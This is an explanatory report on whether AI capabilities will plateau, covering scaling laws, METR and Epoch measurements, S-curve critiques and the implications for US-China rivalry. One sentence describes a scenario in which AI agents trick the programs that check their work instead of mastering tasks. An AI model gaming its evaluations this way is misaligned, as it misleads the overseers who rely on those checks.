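# Will AI progress plateau, and what would a plateau mean for US-China competition?

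## What is a plateau, and why does it matter to the United States and China?

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period of years in which the capabilities of the best AI systems improve little, or far more slowly than before. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. A plateau would affect the rivalry between the United States and China because the value of a technological lead depends on how fast the technology is improving.

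### How developers build and improve a model

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the output, and training adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage of text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

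Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model produces answers or takes actions, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, which makes good ones more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human judges. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code, so developers can repeat the process on a huge scale without waiting for people. This partly explains why current systems are strong in these fields.

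A third method applies to models that have already been trained. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference scaling means letting the model use more compute (computing power) on each task, usually by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle whose answer is coffee beans. A model that answers immediately says "a sugar cube" and gives reasons for it, while one that reasons first considers a pencil and a candle, rejects them because they fit the riddle poorly, and then reaches the correct answer.

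Scaling means improving AI with more compute, data and model size rather than with a new method. Developers can scale pre-training, RL and inference separately. They pay for pre-training and RL once per model, but for inference scaling every time somebody uses the model. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and RL that trains models to reason became a new focus in 2024. A claim that "scaling has stopped working" may therefore be true of pre-training while the best systems still improve through RL and inference scaling.

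### Four things that people call a plateau

The simplest kind of plateau is a ceiling on what the method can do, beyond which more compute and data yield almost nothing. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes such a plateau among its four scenarios, which Bengio and colleagues adopted. In this scenario, the AI systems of 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable, need a lot of human checking and cannot robustly learn new skills. The historical parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has a similar scenario, in which developers run short of useful data and AI agents learn to trick the programs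 that check their work instead of mastering the task.

If AI hit a ceiling below general capability, only a new method would get it any further. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, because engineers can copy a digital mind, speed it up and enlarge its memory in ways that biology does not permit. They also say that the present approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. Both claims can be true, since the first is about machine intelligence in general and the second is about one way of building it.

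Progress can also slow because the method's inputs grow more slowly, even if the method still works. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly 11 each year. If spending stayed level, that factor would fall to about 4.5, and probably lower in practice, because research on algorithms also uses compute for experiments. Spending could well falter, because training runs are expensive and investors will fund them only while they expect a return. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion.

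AI developers can run short of compute as well as money. In one scenario in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and developers cannot get enough compute. Such a shortage would delay general capability but not rule it out, since chip factories and power stations can still be built later. The delay could be long enough to matter a great deal to a government.

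Other claims of a plateau come from AI's uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged". Early in 2026, the leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet they had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from small errors during long tasks. Some of those gaps may have closed since, but abilities remain uneven. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, while OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They add that fields such as biology may depend on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive than running a program. A programmer and a biologist could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same year's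 releases had changed anything.

AI will fall short of general capability as long as gaps of this sort remain, because the term covers nearly all cognitive work. But the gaps may be less of a barrier than they seem. AI research consists largely of code and measurable results, so a system with serious weaknesses elsewhere might still speed up the research that removes them.

Finally, capable systems may change the economy slowly, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, has its own obstacles. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems for health care that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. For this reason, the Government Office for Science scores capability and adoption separately. Slow diffusion is a plateau only in a loose sense, because it does not stop AI from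 reaching general capability.

Conversely, the best model could stop improving while AI spread through factories, hospitals and armies as computing costs fell. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

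### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Whether a plateau would come before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends in part on how AGI is defined. On a strict definition, AGI, or "general capability", is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues use a lower threshold, roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Some executives think the industry has already reached AGI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that created AGI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". But the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test on which Astra did very well, do not accept a top score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles lack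 the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The choice of definition affects whether a plateau comes before or after AGI. In the Government Office for Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, the AI systems of 2030 write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, while skilled humans remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended tasks. That world reached AGI in 2026 and then slowed down by Huang's usage, but never reached it by the strict definition. The strict definition is more useful for strategy because a government mostly wants to know whether AI could do the work of its best scientists and planners, which the median human does not do.

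Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues give the demanding example of a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They treat AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum, with no exact line between them.

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does the research. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) opens with his 1965 remark that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers disagree about the pace. *Artificial General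 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view, in which AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, and the public will see the effects of each step before the next. The fast view is that most of the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before outsiders notice it.

### Two countries and a lead of seven months

The United States and China dominate AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. It estimates that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train and run AI) and China had about 15 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. China also trains close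 to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. Washington and its allies use export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. It attributes much of China's closeness to fast-following, which means advancing more cheaply by copying, learning from or buying what the leader has already proved.

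Suppose that the lag is seven months when AI research becomes fully automated. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if research effort pays off as well as past data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. Seven months at that pace would bring roughly six years of progress at today's rate. If the follower still trailed by seven months, its rival would be several generations ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use this acceleration to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, but they add that the spread of the technology could help preserve checks on power. Their calculation rests on limited data and a simplified model.

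If the best model instead hardly changes for five years, a follower seven months behind catches up within the first year, provided it can get the chips it needs. Neither country then has a better model than the other for the remaining four years or more, and the advantage depends on price, manufacturing, energy and how well firms and armies use AI. The Government Office for Science expects such a world to suit China's industrial strengths, and thinks slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States. It presents this as a scenario for testing policy and does not give it a probability.

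The effect of a plateau on US-China competition would depend on its cause. If the method itself has reached its limit, the leader cannot improve further and the follower catches up. Export controls would then do little to protect the American lead once China had enough chips to reach that limit. If progress has slowed only because compute is scarce, more chips still produce a better model, and the country with most of the chips can stay ahead. In that case, export controls would do a great deal to protect the American lead.

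American policy already relies on the size of the US lead over China in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington made a similar argument. They wanted stricter controls first so that a slowdown would feel safe later. When Qian asked them, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer.

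## Have AI capabilities levelled off so far?

AI capabilities had not levelled off by November 2026. The two broadest measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose at least as fast in 2025 and 2026 as in earlier years. But both measures are less reliable for the strongest models. AI also seems to have improved more on tests with checkable answers than on ordinary work.

### How long a task can AI finish?

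METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives the formula that METR fits: p = σ((log h − log t) · β). p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's horizon, the value of t at which p is exactly one half. β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR's original study used 170 tasks, ranging from small software chores to research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

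AI time horizons have grown faster in recent years, by both METR's and Globaia's figures. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours by April 2026. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Globaia's chart shows 129 days since 2023.

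A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it is not dependable for 12 hours of work. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 70 minutes.

The measure also becomes unreliable at the top of its range. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR 2026, February progress report), so a few successes or failures on the longest ones can change a strong model's score a lot. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't measure some model releases because it lacks the capacity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

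### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests they took. ECI scores can keep rising after any single test has become too easy.

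Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though Epoch warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

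The latest scores are higher still. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Globaia reports 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That eight-point gain took about two months, compared with about seven at the usual rate. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models, which can shift scores by a few points, so part of the gain may disappear. But GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the best score rose 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 20 points in the nearly 14 months between the first release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

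A three-month pause in progress might not show up in the index, but a year without progress would be hard to miss. Epoch's 90% interval for a single model is often three to five points wide, which equals about two to four months of progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covered models that the public has not seen, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the later pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

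That estimate depends on a few models and on how one fits the trend line. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, got a good fit with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times the old one. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump and no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. None of these readings shows a slowdown, but outsiders cannot determine which is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

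### Two tests that AI nearly completed

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it without instructions. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% at the release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. The harness alone accounts for the 37-point gap, which shows that a score can depend heavily on the software around the model.

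FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI later reported scores of 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Vellum, a software company. These scores are not strictly comparable with the original 5%, because Epoch had replaced the first 50 problems with a corrected set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

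Percentage scores like these are poor evidence for or against a plateau. They can't exceed 100%, so they must level off even if AI keeps improving. How fast they rise depends partly on how similar the problems are in difficulty. If most of the problems are slightly too hard for current models, a modestly better model can solve nearly all of them at once.

### A competing hypothesis: progress as an S-curve

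Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). This curve grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest halfway up, at its inflection point, and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had also tried a sigmoid and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

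They then proposed a second model, which explains why growth might have looked exponential. It splits a model's horizon into a base ability, which comes from pre-training and other training without reasoning, and a reasoning ability:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The two γ terms are fitted constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the formula multiplies base and reasoning ability, a fast rise in reasoning can keep the total growing after the base has slowed. The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026.

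Ge and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. The product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and flattens after the last one does. On this view, extending METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving at regular intervals.

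The support from the data is weaker than it looks. The simple S-curve misses the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root mean squared error), compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring error in minutes gives little weight to the early models, whose horizons were seconds long, so it favours a curve that closely matches the last few. The split model misses by about 14 minutes and has more parameters than METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous, that they tested each curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply. They present the model as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have refuted METR.

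Later models have exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve, which is twice the curve's height at its inflection point in June 2025. *The Autonomous Frontier* lists METR's original measurements of 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the curve's height in June was somewhere near 1 hour 45 minutes and its ceiling about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the fit, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks. Opus 4.6 later scored about 12 hours on the newer set.

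The split model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have been about 5 hours in April 2026. METR measured roughly 17, so both forecasts were too low for the first half of the year. METR's tasks are too short to test the forecast for the second half. The ECI measures capabilities more broadly, and it kept rising through November, so a general plateau from July is unlikely.

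A defender of the theory could reply that another technology had arrived and started its own S-curve. The theory allows this, but if curves can be added afterwards, it can fit almost any record. Testing it would require predicting the number of breakthroughs in advance. The theory's point that holds up better is that steady growth in the total does not show that any single method still has room to grow.

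### Why an S-curve is hard to see early

Even a correct forecast of a plateau would have little support in the data until late. Suppose that the horizon follows a logistic curve with ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the inflection point t₀, this is almost the same as the exponential K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1 − h/K, so the curve falls short of its exponential extrapolation by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. It is 10% short at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at half.

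With an initial doubling time of 129 days, the figures work out as follows.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 130 days | 28 months |
| 10% | 10% | 143 days | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 172 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | 258 days | 0 |

METR's error bars are far wider than the shortfalls that would appear early in the approach to a ceiling. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so even half the estimate would lie inside the interval. A trend through many models is more precise than any single estimate because some errors cancel out, but errors that come from the tasks do not, since every model takes the same ones. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and cut the time horizons of recent models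 by up to 20%, as much as the shortfall expected a fifth of the way to a ceiling.

If the 17-hour reading of April 2026 was a tenth of the way up such a curve, the ceiling would be 170 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and growth would start to slow visibly during 2027. METR's record does not rule that out. It is much better evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, which AI has already passed.

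### Do benchmarks flatter progress?

Some faults in benchmarks hide progress. When the best models all score near the top, a test can no longer separate them, and improvement seems to stop. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found the top five coding models within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. Faulty tests can also hide progress. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions.

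Other faults exaggerate progress. The same audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Passing the automatic checks is also easier than doing the job well. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that the software's maintainers would reject half of the passing fixes for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

The larger worry is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks where RL works best. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

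Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes the strongest case that AI's performance on real work lags behind what benchmark charts suggest. In September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat for the year. By November, he had newer data from OpenAI, covering June to October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he described growth in the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI, though it was far slower than forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart. He thinks benchmarks mislead because their makers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real jobs.

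This evidence deserves weight because it concerns the work that AI companies most want to automate. But it covers only a few months, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures. Researchers may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even at a fixed task length.

Other evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at messy work. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance jobs, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model and no more than 21.3% for the other models it lists. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, but the gain is large. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review based on a range of practical tasks, calls the model "almost" AGI but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The evidence from real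 work suggests that AI is less capable than benchmarks imply, and perhaps improving more slowly, but it does not show that progress has stopped.

### Why people announced a wall in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Many took this to mean that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

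OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models that September. Its o1 model scored 142.7 on the ECI in December and o3 scored 147.1 the following April. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% from October 2024, just before the reports of a wall. The slower progress of models without reasoning suggests that Sutskever was largely right about pre-training, but it was a mistake to conclude that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

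GPT-5 prompted a second round of such claims in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found a modest step. Much of their disappointment came from comparing it with o3, which was less than four months old. GPT-5 was about 28 ECI points above GPT-4, but frequent releases had divided that leap into small steps, and GPT-5 was only 3 points above o3. Its time horizon was about one and a half times o3's, which implies a doubling time of roughly six months and fits METR's long-run trend. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's.

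## Does each increase in compute buy less than the last?

Yes, each additional unit of pre-training compute lowers a model's error by less than the one before. Researchers have known this since at least 2020, but AI kept improving because developers multiplied their compute and learned to use it more efficiently. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning and inference scaling, and new text is running short, so it is less clear how long these gains can continue.

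### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, from fewer than a thousand weights to 1.5 billion, and measured how well each one predicted unfamiliar text. When a model had enough data and the right size for its compute, its error followed a simple rule:

error = constant × compute^(−a)

The error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that the error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute and a is about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

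Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calls this "poor but predictable scaling" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the formula, each step cut the error by only about 19%. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers had already halved the error once with a million-fold increase in compute, but he doubted that they could do it twice more.

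Many researchers add a floor to the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this version:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L(C) is the error at compute C, and L∞ is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α then applies only to the error above the floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies still find an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave the floor out. OpenAI fitted a formula with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But these formulas are fitted to measurements, and no theorem guarantees that they hold beyond the measured range.

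### Why diminishing returns are not a ceiling

Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by 11%, no matter how many increases came before. Each 11% cut therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Under this law, progress would stop only when developers could no longer pay for the next increase.

One explanation for these endless small gains is that the world contains a huge number of rare facts and patterns. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay about the limits of scaling, suggests that a model first learns whatever appears often in its training text, then has to learn what appears once in a hundred billion tokens, then once in a trillion, and so on.

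Small falls in error can still bring new abilities because the error is an average over all text, most of which is easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so its error on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. If its average error was 2 before, the average falls by only 0.005, or 0.25%, yet the model can now do something it could not do at all. GPT-3 wrote visibly better text than GPT-2 after a modest fall in error. Ord adds that the financial returns to AI may grow much faster than its accuracy, in which case expensive scaling can still pay for itself.

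In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that they would level off near 95%. He concluded that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. But any percentage score has to level off, and he anchored the curve to only two models. His result is therefore weak evidence of a limit to scaling or of what the same models could do on harder tests.

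### Ord's case that compute is losing its power

Ord argues that compute will drive AI progress less than it did, for reasons that go beyond Kaplan and colleagues' formula. He begins with pre-training, which OpenAI scaled up about a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scaled it up another tenfold, but OpenAI then quietly retired the model, and developers turned to reinforcement learning instead. Another tenfold increase may have cost more than it was worth, so this shift does not show that the scaling law failed.

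RL, however, gives a model much less information to learn from. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that pre-training supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of a run. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens, or a million on tasks that take people an hour or more, before it receives at most one bit telling it whether its answer was right. The result carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost always the expected result. Ord warns that these are upper limits on learning, that partial credit could supply more information, and that a lot of internet text teaches a model little of value. He expects RL to produce deep skills in the areas developers choose to train, with less of the unplanned breadth that pre-training gave.

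A low but constant yield of information cannot explain why RL would scale worse than pre-training, as one reader pointed out in *How well does RL scale*, a discussion of Ord's work. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for every gain, the first gain would take far more compute, but the next would still take the same number of further tenfold increases. Ord accepted this and suggested that longer answers could partly explain the difference. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model with RL, its answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, which halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The reader replied that developers could avoid some of this by controlling the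 length of answers.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

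Later models fit the pattern. On another version of AIME, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same score with about a third as many tokens. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was similar.

Ord compared RL with pre-training using two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. A 100-fold increase in pre-training is about one jump between GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching that jump takes a million-fold increase in RL compute.

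Scaling up RL was still good value at first because developers had used so little of it that large increases added little to the total cost of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. xAI suggested that it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

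That leaves inference scaling. In Ord's account, most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning, which makes every use more expensive. A typical subscriber pays about a dollar a day. At a constant price per token, a 1,000-fold increase in inference would raise that to $1,000 a day, and Ord doubts that most people would pay more than about $10. One participant in the discussion replied that customers will pay more for longer tasks because those tasks are worth more to them, especially if the alternative is to hire somebody.

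On 16 February 2026, Ord predicted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that there would be a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He allowed for two more tenfold increases in RL, and for new ideas that might revive an existing method or add another. His *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with a wide 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

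### Epoch's reply

The same day, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted much of this, including that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs and that users bear the cost. But it argued that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the fastest rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

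The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast efficiency improves. In the discussion of his essay, Ord assumed that efficiency gains cut the cost of inference by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, 1,000 times as much inference would cost the same as the original amount after six years, compared with three to four years at Epoch's rate. Epoch cautions that its figure may be too high for real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

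Epoch also considers the RL data too limited to support the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI's charts contain few data points and omit absolute compute figures, and RL methods have probably improved since. In a comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1.

Research on RL scaling supports this caution. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems that a model solves, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes it as follows:

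R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The score R starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that this curve and one with no ceiling both fitted its experiments almost perfectly, because the flat part appears only late in training. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every RL environment. None of this work comes close to supporting a 10,000-fold extrapolation, whether pessimistic or optimistic. Even a real ceiling would apply only to one set of tasks, and developers can add harder ones.

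### What the models of 2026 leave of Ord's case

The best ECI score has risen somewhat faster than usual since GPT-5, so the slight slowdown that Ord expected in 2026 has not appeared. This is only mild evidence against his view, because he had said that two more tenfold increases in RL were affordable and that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might keep rising as companies spent more on inference. His forecast for 2027 has yet to be tested.

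Ord's million-fold estimate is the weakest part of his case. It multiplies several rough ratios, and small changes in them change the result enormously. His figures imply that RL needs three tenfold increases in compute to match one in pre-training. The reader who raised the objection about information guessed that the true number is between 1.5 and 2, not three. Matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than a million times more.

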